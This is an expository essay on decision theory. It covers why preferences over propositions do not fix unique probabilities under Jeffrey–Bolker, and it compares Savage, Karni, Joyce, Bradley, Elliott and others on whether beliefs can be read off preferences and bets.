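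Iris satisfies even state neutrality, the axiom of Savage's that seems to exclude her. It requires that learning which state is actual not change how the agent ranks the outcomes. Iris meets this requirement because she prefers a cake to no cake in both kinds of weather, and the axiom restricts only the order of the outcomes in each state, not how much better one is than another. Since Iris and Ada have the same preferences between acts, Iris satisfies every axiom that Ada does.

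The uniqueness of Savage's probabilities therefore depends on a further assumption, that constant acts have constant utility. A cake, for example, must count as equally good whatever the weather. Karni calls this a convention, because no choice could refute it. He also thinks it can do practical harm, and cites a result about insurance in which the wrong probabilities fit a customer's original preferences but give the wrong preferences after new information arrives. An insurer who then revised her policy might offer terms that she would accept but that would not lead her to take as much care as the insurer expected.

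### Why propositions leave less room than acts

Karni can choose any positive weights γ(s), but the weights in the Jeffrey–Bolker theory must have the form 1 + cV. This is because an act has an outcome in every state, so its value is always an average over all the states, and changing the weights changes the total by the same factor, E, for every act. The desirability of a proposition is an average over only the worlds in which it is true, so changing the weights can affect different propositions differently.

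Suppose we multiply Ada's probabilities by 3/2 for heads and 1/2 for tails, and divide her desirabilities by the same numbers. "Sun and heads" and "sun and tails" each had probability 1/4 and desirability 1. Their probabilities are now 3/8 and 1/8, and their desirabilities are 2/3 and 2. Ada was indifferent between them, but now she prefers "sun and tails". Her preferences among Savage's acts would not have changed. If we apply the same weights to sun and rain instead, we get Ben's outlook, and the ranking of propositions stays the same.

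We can work out which weights preserve this ranking. Let g(A) be the average weight on a proposition A, with the weights scaled so that g(T) = 1, and set V(T) = 0 as usual. Then the new probability of A is P(A)g(A) and its new desirability is V(A)/g(A).

If A and B have the same desirability v, and v is not zero, the agent will stay indifferent between them only if g(A) = g(B). The average weight on a proposition therefore depends only on its desirability, and we can write it as g(v). Now suppose that A and B are incompatible and have desirabilities v and w, and let t be the probability of A given that one of them is true. The desirability of "A or B" is tv + (1 − t)w, and the average weight on it is tg(v) + (1 − t)g(w). So

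g(tv + (1 − t)w) = tg(v) + (1 − t)g(w).

An atomless algebra contains suitable propositions for every proportion t, so the graph of g is a straight line. The tautology has desirability 0 and weight 1, so g(0) = 1. Therefore g(v) = 1 + cv, which is the tilt.

The table compares the three cases. Its last column shows how many numbers we could choose freely if the agent's beliefs and values varied across ten possibilities.

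| What the agent ranks | Assumption about value | Permitted weights on probability | Free numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savage's acts | Each outcome is worth the same in every state | Only equal weights | 0 |
| Propositions | None of this kind | 1 + cV | 1 |
| Savage's acts | An outcome's worth may vary with the state | Any positive weights | 9 |

Jeffrey and Bolker's theory therefore leaves more freedom in the choice of probabilities and utilities than Savage's does if we accept his convention about constant acts, and less if we don't. Without the convention, preferences among his acts also omit information that the ranking of propositions includes. If Iris hates rain, her dislike lowers the value of every act by the same amount, so it never affects her choices between them, but it does affect where she ranks the proposition that it rains.

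### Savage's outcomes without his acts

Samet and Schmeidler propose a compromise between the two theories. They keep Savage's states and consequences (his word for outcomes) but fix a single act. Once Eve has sent her paper to a particular journal, each state determines the verdict, so the description of the state can include it. Eve then ranks sets of these "comprehensive" states the way Jeffrey's agent ranks propositions.

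Samet and Schmeidler developed this model with games in mind. In an example of Savage's, a cook has broken five eggs into a bowl and wonders whether the sixth is rotten. They add a seller, who can tell good eggs from rotten ones and wonders what the cook will do with the one he sells her. To reason about each other's beliefs, the cook and the seller need a common set of states, which must describe what both of them do and therefore what happens as a result. The game theorist Robert Aumann used such states in 1987 but relied on Savage for the players' probabilities, even though Savage's states do not include acts or consequences.

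According to one of their axioms, nothing else matters to Eve once she knows the verdict. "Accepted, and Alice handled it" is exactly as good as "accepted". We can therefore tell from her ranking which propositions are consequences, whereas Savage has to know this in advance. "Alice has it" is not a consequence, because adding "and it needs a revision" makes it better. The axiom also ensures that each consequence has the same value in every state where it occurs, which was the purpose of Savage's convention.

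But the probabilities are still not unique. Samet and Schmeidler prove that the ranking determines the probability of every event given each consequence. For example, in every representing pair, the probability that Alice has Eve's paper is 3/4 given acceptance, 1/2 given revision and 3/8 given rejection. But the probabilities of the verdicts can vary together along a line between the limits we found earlier for Eve, and moving along this line is the same as changing the tilt.

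Samet and Schmeidler also show that a certain product of optimism and contentment stays constant along the line. With three consequences, it is

[V(accepted) − V(revision)] / [V(revision) − V(rejected)] × P(accepted)/P(rejected).

With Eve's original numbers, this is 6/7 × 1/2 = 3/7. After a tilt of 1/10, the first ratio falls to 5/21 and the second rises to 9/5, so their product is still 3/7. This is the same fraction as in Eve's indifference between a revision and "accepted, or rejected and the spinner lands in a certain three sevenths of the dial". Her indifference determines the product of two ratios, the probability of acceptance to that of rejection and her possible gain to her possible loss, but it does not determine either ratio separately.

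Savage therefore needs both of his unusual assumptions to make probability unique. Samet and Schmeidler still assume that the value of an outcome does not depend on the state, but they drop the arbitrary acts, and preferences then do not fix the tilt. Karni's argument keeps the arbitrary acts but lets value depend on the state, which allows almost any change of probability.

### Other ways to enlarge the ranking

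Karni still tries to identify an agent's beliefs from choices, but he replaces states with "effects", which the agent's actions can influence. In one of his examples, a patient's state of health is an effect, diet and exercise are actions, a cholesterol test provides an observation, and an insurance policy is a bet. The patient ranks plans that specify an action and a bet for each possible test result.

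Some bets pay exactly enough to make up for the difference between good and bad effects. A patient who held such a bet would not care whether she became ill, so a bad test result would not change how strongly she preferred one diet to another. We can use this pattern in her choices to identify a bet that is equally good for her in every state of health. With Savage's constant acts, we had to assume that they were equally good in every state.

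However, the method works only if the agent's actions can influence the effects. Nothing Ada does influences the weather, so a forecast would give her no reason to change her efforts to prevent rain, whichever bet she held. Every bet on the weather would pass Karni's test, and the test would not reveal how likely she thinks sun is.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, Richard Bradley enlarged Jeffrey's set of propositions by adding indicative conditionals, such as "if it is sunny, we will get a cake". He showed in 1998 that a preference ranking that includes them can determine a unique probability, and desirability up to the choice of a zero and a unit. "If it is sunny we will get a cake, and if it rains we won't" is much like one of Savage's bets, but Ada can regard it as something that might be true.

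Bolker's theorem applies to every complete atomless algebra, however rich, so adding propositions fixes the tilt only if they make Ada's preferences unbounded or the ranking has to satisfy further conditions. Bradley adds axioms that apply specifically to conditionals. To accept his result as an account of Ada's beliefs, we have to accept those axioms as well as the extra preferences.

In the discussion of *Subjective naturalism in decision theory*, one of its three writers describes the freedom in Jeffrey and Bolker's theory as a built-in form of imprecision. The writer adds that it can be removed either by requiring unbounded utility or by adding judgements about which of two propositions is more probable, and treating these judgements as basic instead of deriving them from preferences.

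## The view that beliefs are facts in their own right

Treating judgements of likelihood as basic makes sense if belief exists apart from preference, a position philosophers call realism about degrees of belief. On this view, Ada and Ben rank every proposition in the same order but really have different beliefs, because Ada thinks sun and rain equally likely and Ben thinks sun three times as likely as rain. Bolker's theorem then shows only that preferences are incomplete evidence about beliefs.

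### Beliefs without desires

Joyce imagines a Buddhist who has extinguished all her desires. She can still think some events unlikely and regard some things as evidence for others. But she is indifferent between all propositions, and every probability function represents that ranking equally well. If her beliefs were only what her preferences determine, she would have no beliefs.

The same problem arises for people with ordinary desires. When Carla cared only about her team's cup match, her preferences did not reveal whether she thought a normal-time win more likely than a defeat, but they did once she was also waiting for medical results. It is hard to believe that she had no opinion about the match until she began to worry about her health. Joyce makes the general point, which Jeffrey credited to Isaac Levi, that what people can believe does not depend on how strongly they prefer good things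 to bad.

Suppose Ada calls off the picnic, stops caring about the weather, and cares only about a chess match she considers unrelated to it. Sun is now a neutral proposition, so it has the same probability in every representing pair, and her new preferences determine that this probability is 1/2. If she believed only what her preferences determine, she would have acquired a definite opinion about the weather by ceasing to care about it. A realist can say that she had the opinion all along, and that caring about the weather made it harder to detect.

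Someone who thinks preferences are the only facts might reply that Ada's beliefs are whatever her preferences would determine if she had other desires. But this reply assumes that her desires could change while her beliefs stayed the same, which already treats beliefs and desires as separate.

### Confidence as a second ranking

Joyce therefore describes an agent by a preference ranking and a confidence ranking. The confidence ranking records, for any two propositions, whether the agent is at least as confident of one as of the other. Neither ranking contains numbers.

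The confidence ranking has its own laws, which Joyce takes from De Finetti. It must be complete and transitive, and rank the tautology above the contradiction. An agent must also be at least as confident of A as of B exactly when she is at least as confident of "A or D" as of "B or D", for any D incompatible with both A and B. Villegas proved in 1964 that if the ranking is also continuous and has no atoms, exactly one probability function agrees with it. A spinner example shows why this is plausible. If Ben is exactly as confident of sun as he is that the spinner will land in a sector covering three quarters of the dial, his probability for sun must be 3/4.

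Joyce argues that we can't derive these laws from laws of preference. Suppose Ada were more confident of sun than of heads, and more confident of rain than of tails. No probability function could agree with her, because sun and rain would both need a probability above 1/2. Yet her preferences could satisfy all of Bolker's axioms. She also wouldn't contradict any manifest comparison, since the probability of sun can be anything between 0 and 1 in the pairs that represent her preferences. Joyce concludes that obeying the laws of probability is a separate requirement of rational belief.

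### How one judgement fixes the tilt

A tilt changes the probability of A from P(A) to P(A)(1 + cV(A)). So if an agent is at least as confident of A as of B, the tilt must satisfy

P(A)(1 + cV(A)) ≥ P(B)(1 + cV(B)).

Since PV is Q, we can rewrite this as

[P(A) − P(B)] + c[Q(A) − Q(B)] ≥ 0.

Unless Q(A) and Q(B) are equal, this inequality sets an upper or lower limit on c. If the agent is exactly as confident of A as of B, the left side must be zero, which leaves only one value:

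c = [P(B) − P(A)] / [Q(A) − Q(B)].

For Ada, P(sun) and P(rain) are both 1/2, while Q(sun) is 1/2 and Q(rain) is −1/2. If she judges sun and rain equally likely, c must therefore be 0. The table shows what other judgements about how likely sun is would imply for someone with her preferences.

| Judgement | Permitted tilts |
|---|---|
| None | −1 < c < 1 |
| Sun is at least as likely as rain | 0 ≤ c < 1 |
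| Sun is at least as likely as a sector covering 3/5 of the dial | 1/5 ≤ c < 1 |
| Sun is exactly as likely as a sector covering 3/4 of the dial | c = 1/2 |
| Sun and rain are equally likely | c = 0 |

One judgement can determine a person's beliefs on other subjects. Suppose Eve thinks that an acceptance is exactly as likely as a sector covering 9/20 of the dial. Her probability for acceptance is 1/4 + 2c, so c must be 1/10. This is the tilt we applied to her outlook earlier, and it also determines her probabilities for the other verdicts and for Alice's handling the paper.

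Any further judgement has to fit this tilt. If Eve also thought rejection exactly as likely as heads, c would have to be 0, so no representing pair would fit both judgements. Her preferences fix the probability of "accepted, or rejected and the spinner lands in one of the first four of five sectors" at 0.65, because she is neutral about it. Her two judgements would make it 0.45 + (4/5 × 0.5) = 0.85. The confidence ranking can therefore conflict with the preference ranking, so it is more than a restatement of her preferences.

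Joyce proves that if both rankings obey their own laws and fit together, a unique probability represents the confidence ranking and, with a suitable desirability, the preference ranking too. One of his conditions for this fit closely resembles the test for equal probability. Eve ranked the two deadlines for a revision equally, but preferred "accepted, or revision in spring" to "accepted, or revision in autumn". Joyce requires anyone with these preferences to be at least as confident of a revision in autumn as of one in spring.

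This helps with the earlier difficulty that impartiality seemed reasonable only if we assumed Eve already had beliefs of the right kind. A realist can make that assumption openly, and can explain that the test gives consistent results because it detects those beliefs.

Few people could compare every pair of propositions for likelihood, so Joyce requires only that a person's judgements could be extended to a complete ranking without breaking the laws. If Ada judges only that sun is likelier than a sector covering 2/5 of the dial and less likely than one covering 3/5, her tilt lies between −1/5 and 1/5. The remaining indeterminacy reflects the vagueness of her opinion about the weather.

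### Beliefs under a supposition

In *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), Joyce extends both rankings to judgements an agent makes while supposing something to be true. An agent can do this in more than one way. In the twins' dilemma, if you treat your own niceness as evidence, you become 90 per cent confident that your twin is nice too, and acting nicely is worth 4.5. If you instead suppose that you bring about your own niceness, your opinion of your twin should not change. If you think she is equally likely to be nice or nasty, acting nicely is worth 2.5 and acting nastily 4. Joyce thinks that people who disagree about what to do here can share one theory of value and differ only over which kind of supposition should guide choice.

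Preferences alone would allow a separate tilt for each supposition, but the confidence rankings remove this freedom. Joyce then matches the desirability scales by finding two propositions under one supposition that are exactly as good as two under another, much as two known temperatures are enough to convert Celsius to Fahrenheit. The result is a unique probability for each supposition and a single desirability scale whose zero and unit can be chosen freely. He assumes that supposing something changes an agent's beliefs but never her basic desires, so the value of a fully specified outcome stays the same.

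He also calls it "wrong-headed" to reduce the laws of rational belief to those of rational desire, partly because doing so requires implausibly rich preferences. For example, some theories require that for any two events, some act would compensate for the difference between them. Some act would then have to make you indifferent between an asteroid destroying all life in the next five minutes and a thousand years of peace.

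### Bradley's conditional prospects

Bradley (2006), in *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory*, still starts from preferences alone, but develops his earlier idea of having the agent rank conditional prospects, such as "if it is sunny, we will get a cake", as well as ordinary propositions. With the desirability of the tautology at zero, the value of a conditional prospect is

V(if A, then B) = P(A)[V(A and B) − V(A)].

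In other words, we take the amount that B would add to A, and weight it by how likely A is. It follows that the value of "if A, then B, and if not A, then D" is

P(A)V(A and B) + P(not A)V(not A and D).

This is how Savage calculates the value of an act, except that the value of an outcome may now depend on the state. Bradley therefore treats Savage's theory and Jeffrey's as parts of a single theory, with each part applying to a different kind of prospect.

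For example, Ada and Ben value the prospect "if the coin lands heads it will be sunny, and if it lands tails it will rain" at 0 and −2/3 respectively, the same values they gave the gamble in which a coin decides the weather. These values show how bad rain is for each of them compared with how good sun is, so a ranking that includes conditional prospects can determine a unique probability.

Unlike the gamble, the prospect does not require Ben to imagine a strange causal connection, but it is hard to say what he is ranking instead. If we read each conditional as ruling out only the worlds where its first part is true and its second part false, the whole prospect is true in the same worlds as "sun and heads, or rain and tails". Ben is neutral about that proposition. Bradley must therefore deny that conditional prospects are just sets of possible worlds.

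Bradley has an independent reason to deny this. He thinks our confidence in "if A, then B" should equal the probability of B given A, which fits much of how we reason with conditionals. David Lewis and others proved that this principle leads to absurd results if conditionals obey the standard logic of propositions. Many philosophers gave up the principle in response, but Bradley keeps it and rejects the standard logic for conditionals.

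His theorem also needs strong assumptions about what the agent can compare. One is that, for any propositions A and B, some addition to A would make it exactly as good as B. Ada violates this assumption because she cares only about the weather, and nothing added to rain would make it as good as sun. Joyce objected to a similar assumption in Bradley's earlier work. Bradley admits the assumption is strong, but says its only role is to make the proof easier.

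Another of Bradley's axioms requires that for any two prospects there be a third whose desirability is the sum of theirs. Applying the axiom repeatedly makes desirability unbounded in both directions. The desirability of a conditional prospect is an average of the desirabilities of ordinary propositions, so those must be unbounded too. In a complete atomless algebra, Bolker's theorem would then make probability unique without any conditionals. Bradley says that he could restrict the axiom to prospects within certain bounds, though the mathematics would be harder. Only the restricted version would help with agents like Eve, whose desirabilities are bounded above and below.

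### Preferences as what beliefs and values require

Joyce and Bradley both prove representation theorems, but Easwaran (2014) argues in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* that decision theory can do without them. He says that on the usual interpretation, probabilities and utilities are only mathematical constructions from preferences. The rule to maximise expected utility then gives no guidance, because an agent whose preferences did not fit a given probability and utility would not have that probability and utility.

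Given Fay's beliefs and values, hiring the pump was worth 30 units to her. Suppose she nevertheless prefers not to hire it. If her preferences define her beliefs and values, we must conclude either that we were wrong about what she believes or values, or that no probability and utility functions fit her preferences. But if her beliefs and values exist independently of her preferences, we can say that she has made a mistake and ought to hire the pump.

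Easwaran therefore starts with probabilities and utilities and asks what preferences they require. He begins with a limited principle, roughly that we ought to prefer an act that turns out better whatever happens. He then adds cases in which we ought to be indifferent. If we ought to prefer A to B, and ought to be indifferent between B and C, then we ought to prefer A to C. With some natural assumptions, steps like these generate all the preferences of standard expected utility theory and more, and he proves that they never contradict one another. He doesn't claim to have refuted the usual approach.

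If we proceed in this order, we have no reason to expect preferences to determine a unique probability function. Ada and Ben start from different outlooks that happen to require the same ranking of propositions. Easwaran also cites Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg, who criticised the assumption that the probability function in a representation theorem matches the agent's degrees of belief. This assumption is especially doubtful in Jeffrey's theory, where most rankings have infinitely many such functions and at most one could match exactly.

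But if preferences don't explain why beliefs should obey the laws of probability, something else must. Easwaran points to arguments that start from the aim of believing what is true. Joyce gave one in 1998, using a measure of how close degrees of belief are to the truth. It doesn't involve preferences between acts, so it could apply even to the Buddhist who wants nothing.

### Which differences are real

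A realist still has to say which features of a probability function correspond to something in the mind. Lyle Zynda showed in 2000 why this is not obvious. Suppose an agent maximises expected utility, and we replace her probability function p with b = 9p + 1, which runs from 1 to 10 and so breaks the laws of probability. If we also replace each product pu, where u is utility, with bu − u, which equals 9pu, the value of every act is multiplied by nine. The ranking of acts stays the same, so b fits the agent's preferences as well as p does, and the realist needs some other reason to say that p describes her beliefs.

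Edward Elliott, in *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, answers that p and b describe the same beliefs in different notation. He compares them to scales of length. We normally add the lengths of two rods to find their total length when laid end to end. If we instead assigned the number 10 to the power x to a rod x metres long, we would have to multiply the numbers. We would also have to rewrite any law of physics that mentioned length, but the rods would be no different. For Elliott, two theories have the same structure if one fixed rule translates the belief numbers and a separate rule translates the utilities, without changing which preferences they determine.

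By this standard, a tilt changes more than notation. Ada gives sun and rain the same probability, 1/2, while Ben gives them 3/4 and 1/4. No rule that translates probabilities alone could turn 1/2 into both 3/4 and 1/4. We can calculate Ben's probabilities from Ada's only if we also know her desirabilities, so beliefs and values do not translate separately. This tells us what a realist should say about Ada and Ben, but it can't persuade someone who denies realism, because Elliott chose his standard so that having the same structure would require more than having the same preferences.

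*The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence*, also by Elliott, argues that comparisons of confidence are sometimes insufficient too. Suppose an election has a favourite, a challenger and an outsider. Their chances might be 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6, or 4/8, 3/8 and 1/8. Both sets of numbers rank the possible results in the same order of likelihood. But provided prizes are worth the same whoever wins, getting 1 unit if the challenger wins is as good as getting 2 units if the outsider wins in the first case, and as good as getting 3 units in the second. Preferences therefore provide information about belief that the confidence ranking lacks. A spinner would also provide it, by giving the agent more events to compare.

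Elliott compares belief to density. We can find that one rod is twice as long as another by laying two copies of the shorter one end to end, but joining two equal lumps of lead doesn't produce anything denser, so we have to measure density through its relation to mass and volume. Density is still real, and belief may likewise be real even if we sometimes need preferences to measure it.

In the same paper, Elliott treats Savage's betting test as a claim about how confidence and preference are related, not as a definition of confidence. A realist can then say the claim is false of Iris, who is more confident in sun even though her bets on a cake don't show it.

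### How we can know what someone believes

A natural objection is that nobody can observe a confidence ranking. If we can discover that Ada is as confident of sun as of rain only by watching what she chooses, we learn nothing beyond her preferences, and the tilt remains as undetermined as before.

But we have other evidence, including what people say, what surprises them and how they reason. If Ben says he is fairly sure it will be sunny, and is surprised when it rains, we have good reason to think he is more confident than Ada, whatever their preferences.

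The objector may reply that saying something is also an act, which depends on what the speaker wants. Ben might try to cheer everyone up by saying that he expects sun. We can rely on his word only if we assume that he is trying to tell the truth, but we need the same assumption when he tells us what he prefers. He also can't choose to be surprised as easily as he can choose what to say.

It would also be odd to accept Jeffrey's account of preference but insist that only choices count as evidence. Eve cannot choose the journal's verdict, so we learn that she prefers an acceptance from what she says or from how pleased she would be. If her pleasure is evidence of what she wants, her surprise should be evidence of what she expects. Joyce traces the idea that preferences determine beliefs to behaviourism, the view that psychology should deal only with what we can observe. He thinks behaviourism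 is false but does not argue against it in his paper. He does not need to here, since even a behaviourist can study what people say and how they react.

Such evidence is often rough. A person's expression, for example, doesn't show whether they assign something a probability of 0.5 or 0.55. But since the tilt is a single number, even rough evidence about one belief narrows the range of possible probabilities for all the others. A realist would have no grounds for saying that two people's beliefs differed if they had the same preferences, made the same judgements of likelihood, were surprised by the same things and reasoned in the same way, but Ada and Ben share only their preferences.

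## What choices and bets reveal about beliefs

Suppose we want to find out whether Ada or Ben is more confident that it will be sunny. We could offer them bets instead of asking what they think. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes offering bets as the classical way to measure a degree of belief.

Fay's prices for flood tickets depended on both her beliefs and the value of money to her, and we could still advise her about the pump without separating the two. But as Baccelli points out in *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (2015), we sometimes want to know an expert's beliefs to make our own decisions. Suppose you want to predict an election in a remote country and consult a local expert who thinks a certain candidate will win. She considers him such a disaster that no payoff would matter to her if he won. She therefore has no reason to bet on him, and if you rely on her bets,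 you will predict the wrong winner.

We could correct for this if we knew how much she cared about money in each case. Ada and Ben pose a harder problem, because even someone who knew how they ranked every possible bet could not tell them apart.

### An even bet on sun or rain

Suppose Ada must bet on sun or on rain at even odds. Winning makes her day better by 0.1 and losing makes it worse by 0.1. If she bets on sun, a sunny day has a desirability of 1.1 and a rainy day −1.1. If she bets on rain, the desirabilities are 0.9 and −0.9. She thinks her bet has nothing to do with the weather, and before deciding, she thinks she is equally likely to choose either bet. Each bet then has a desirability of 0, so she is indifferent between them.

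We would expect Ben to bet on sun, since he thinks it three times as likely as rain. If winning were worth 0.1 to him in any weather and his bet told him nothing about the weather, betting on sun would have a desirability of 0.05 and betting on rain −0.05. We could then tell him apart from Ada, but only because he would no longer share all her preferences, which also cover the propositions "I bet on sun" and "I bet on rain". If he does share all her preferences, his attitudes to the bets must also come from hers by a tilt of 1/2.

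| Bet and weather | Ada's P | Ada's V | Ben's P | Ben's V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on sun, sunny | 0.25 | 1.1 | 0.3875 | 0.71 |
| Bet on sun, rainy | 0.25 | −1.1 | 0.1125 | −2.44 |
| Bet on rain, sunny | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3625 | 0.62 |
| Bet on rain, rainy | 0.25 | −0.9 | 0.1375 | −1.64 |

Ben still gives sun a probability of 3/4 overall. His probability for sun is 0.3875/0.5 = 0.775 given that he bets on sun, and 0.725 given that he bets on rain. Both bets have a desirability of 0 for him, so he is indifferent between them, as Ada is.

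Two effects cancel here. The first is that winning matters more to Ben if it rains. Winning is better than losing by about 0.09 on a sunny day and by about 0.81 on a rainy day. This ninefold difference outweighs his three-to-one confidence in sun. If he gave sun a probability of 3/4 whichever bet he made, he would prefer betting on rain to betting on sun by about 0.135.

The second effect is that his bet is evidence about the weather. Betting on sun rather than rain raises his probability for sun by 0.05. A sunny day is better than a rainy one by about 2.7 on average, so this makes betting on sun better news by about 0.05 × 2.7 = 0.135, exactly enough to restore his indifference.

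For Iris, the first effect was enough, because a cake was worth three times as much to her in the rain, which balanced her three-to-one confidence in sun. A tilt overshoots because it divides the value of a small prize by the square of the factor 1 + cV. For Ben, that factor is 3/2 in the sun and 1/2 in the rain, so a small prize matters 3² = 9 times as much in the rain. The bet's effect as evidence offsets the excess.

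Larger bets would not help us tell Ada and Ben apart. If winning and losing changed Ada's day by 0.5 instead of 0.1, Ben would give sun a probability of 0.875 if he bet on it and 0.625 if he bet on rain. He would treat a larger bet on sun as stronger evidence of sun. He would also give himself a probability of 0.625 of winning, while Ada would give herself only 1/2. These beliefs are odd, but they don't affect how he ranks the bets.

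However, it could affect which bet he makes. *Subjective naturalism in decision theory* distinguishes the framework that describes an agent's beliefs and values from the rule she uses to choose. So far we have assumed that Ben chooses whichever bet would be better news. If he followed causal decision theory, he would ignore the evidence his bet provides about the weather, because the bet does not influence the weather. He would keep the probability of sun at 3/4 and bet on rain. Ada would still be indifferent, so their choices could now differ. But unless we knew about Ben's unusual values, we would probably conclude that he expected rain.

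### Left or right

In his post on the rotation, Demski gives a similar example, in which a traveller must choose between two paths without knowing which of two equally likely worlds she is in. In Left World, the left path leads to a rich and charitable city (value +1) and the right path leads to a region full of bandits (−1). In Right World, the left path leads to a nasty swamp (−0.5) and the right path leads to a fairly nice village (+0.5).

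She hasn't decided which way to go, and each combination of world and path has a probability of 1/4. Going left has a desirability of (1 − 0.5)/2 = 0.25 and going right has −0.25, so she goes left.

Demski then rotates the diagram of arrows by 30 degrees. To get his results we have to turn it anticlockwise, which moves the tip of an arrow from (P, Q) to

(P cos 30° − Q sin 30°, P sin 30° + Q cos 30°).

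For example, the arrow for going left in Left World changes from (0.25, 0.25) to about (0.092, 0.342), so its slope rises from 1 to 3.73. As with Ada's arrows, we then divide all the coordinates by the new sum of the horizontal coordinates, which is about 0.866 here.

| World and path | Original P | Original V | New P | New V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left World, left | 0.25 | 1 | 0.106 | 3.73 |
| Left World, right | 0.25 | −1 | 0.394 | −0.27 |
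| Right World, left | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.322 | 0.06 |
| Right World, right | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.178 | 1.51 |

The two worlds are still equally likely, but the traveller's choice is now evidence about which one she is in. The probability of Left World is 0.106/0.428, or about 0.25, if she goes left, and about 0.69 if she goes right, so whichever path she takes is probably the wrong one. This rotation corresponds to a tilt of about −0.58, which makes her a pessimist, whereas Ben was an optimist.

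She still goes left, because going left now has a desirability of about 0.97 and going right about 0.29. The difference between the paths has grown from 2 to 4 in Left World and from 1 to about 1.45 in Right World. Demski gives the last figure as 0.9, which appears to be a slip, but it doesn't affect the example. He suggests the larger difference in Left World makes up for the traveller's reduced control over the outcome.

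One reader asked how an action could be correlated with a hidden fact in this way. Demski agreed that the correlation was weird and said he had not expected it before he worked out the example, but he thought it followed from the axioms and was not a misuse of the picture. Another reader suggested a natural way to exclude it, by requiring the two worlds to be equally likely whichever path she takes.

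### How independence limits the tilt

The reader's requirement is an example of act–state independence, which means that choosing an act gives no evidence about the state of the world. To see how much this restricts the tilt, let A and B be two acts, and let S be a state that has the same probability p, strictly between 0 and 1, given either act. Write the desirabilities of the four combinations as follows.

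| | S | Not S |
|---|---|---|
| A | w | x |
| B | y | z |

A tilt multiplies the probability of each combination by 1 + c times its desirability. The odds on S given A therefore change from p/(1 − p) to

p/(1 − p) × (1 + cw)/(1 + cx),

and the odds on S given B become

p/(1 − p) × (1 + cy)/(1 + cz).

S remains independent of the choice between A and B only if these are equal, which means that

(1 + cw)(1 + cz) = (1 + cx)(1 + cy).

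Multiplying out and collecting terms gives

c[(w − x) − (y − z)] + c²(wz − xy) = 0.

One solution is c = 0, the pair we started with. If wz and xy are different, the other solution is

c = [(y − z) − (w − x)]/(wz − xy),

though it may be outside the permitted range. So unless both coefficients are zero, independence leaves at most one alternative to the original probabilities.

For the traveller, wz and xy are both 0.5, so the second term is zero and the equation becomes 3c = 0. For Ada's bets of 0.1, it becomes 0.4c = 0. In both cases, independence rules out every tilt except c = 0.

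Here is a case with a second solution. Jo is deciding whether to go to the coast or stay at home, and thinks sun and rain equally likely either way. Going to the coast has a desirability of 1 if it is sunny and −0.2 if it rains, while staying at home has a desirability of 0 if it is sunny and −0.8 if it rains. If she thinks she is equally likely to do either, her present prospects have a desirability of 0. The formula gives c = (0.8 − 1.2)/(−0.8) = 1/2, which is within the permitted range. With this tilt, the probability of sun is 5/8 whether she goes to the coast or stays at home. So even if we know her preferences and know that she thinks the weather is independent of her choice, her probability for sun could be either 1/2 or 5/8.

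Adding a third option can settle which of them is right. Suppose Jo could also sleep all day, with a desirability of 0 whatever the weather. The tilt would leave the probability of sun given that she sleeps at 1/2 but raise it to 5/8 given either of the other acts, so the weather would no longer be independent of what she does. More generally, if the state affects the desirability of one act but not of another, requiring the state to be independent of the act rules out every tilt except c = 0.

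Both coefficients are zero exactly when the state makes no difference to how good things are, whichever act the agent chooses, or the act makes no difference, whichever state obtains. Independence then holds for every tilt, so we can't learn anything about the agent's beliefs from it. For example, Ada may think the weather has nothing to do with which shoe she puts on first, but if she doesn't care which shoe goes on first, Ben will think so too.

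If we have an agent's full ranking of propositions, we can often fix the tilt by finding one state that she considers independent of her acts. We don't have to assume, as we did with Savage's constant acts, that a prize is equally valuable in every state. Iris's ranking of Savage's acts left out how much she dislikes rain itself, so independence alone was not enough to reveal her beliefs.

### Is it cheating to assume independence?

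We can't tell from Ben's preferences whether he thinks his bet is independent of the weather, because his ranking is the same as Ada's, and she thinks the bet and the weather are independent. If we recorded his bets and the weather for a year and found no connection, we would have good evidence that his bets are unrelated to the weather, but he might still believe they are related.

Savage's theory assumes that states are independent of acts. It calculates the value of every act with the same state probabilities, so choosing an act can't be evidence about the state. Demski acknowledges that axioms like Savage's make the rotation impossible, but thinks they are "cheating" to rule it out. This complaint is fair if the aim is to derive beliefs from preferences, because independence is itself a fact about what the agent believes, and the theory assumes it from the start.

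The complaint has less force if we accept that people have beliefs that their preferences don't determine. The judgement that sun is equally likely whichever bet you make is then like the other judgements of likelihood we used to fix the tilt. Most people would readily make this judgement, and could explain that the weather doesn't respond to small bets and that nothing influences both their choice of bet and the weather. Ben's probabilities would misdescribe what such a person thinks, so we can rule them out in her case without making independence an axiom.

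We also shouldn't require states to be independent of acts in general. Independence fails in the twins' dilemma, where your own choice is good evidence of your twin's. London and Mohseni note that it also fails in games where your act changes how likely your opponent is to make each move. To use independence, we have to know which states the agent considers independent of her acts.

People can also influence what they bet on. In an example Baccelli takes from the economist Jacques Drèze, we want to know how confident an archer is of hitting various targets. If we offer him $100 for missing one, he may accept the bet and miss on purpose. The bet is then a poor measure of his confidence, because he can profit by changing the outcome, not only by predicting it.

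Economists call this problem moral hazard. Baccelli distinguishes it from a second problem, that the value of a prize may depend on the state. For example, an archer who would never cheat might be such a bad loser that he would not care about any prize after missing. Ben's bets combine the second problem with one similar to the first, since his bet is evidence about the weather but does not cause it. A tilt changes both so that neither shows up in his choices.

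Jeffrey's theory also doesn't specify which propositions are up to the agent. Ada's preference ranking includes both "I bet on sun" and "it is sunny", with nothing to mark that she can make only the first one true. *Subjective naturalism in decision theory* reports in a footnote that Herrmann thinks the framework needs additions to represent how an agent comes to see herself as having control over something. If independence is a claim about the agent's own choices, we need to know which propositions she regards as choices.

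### Mr Smith's bets

Baccelli shows that bets can badly mislead us even when the bettor knows he has no influence on the outcome. His example comes from letters between Aumann and Savage. Mr Smith's wife is gravely ill and needs an operation that will either cure or kill her. In Baccelli's version, Mr Smith may be a surgeon who knows the procedure. His wife wants to know what he really thinks of her chances, so she asks a decision theorist to find out by offering him bets.

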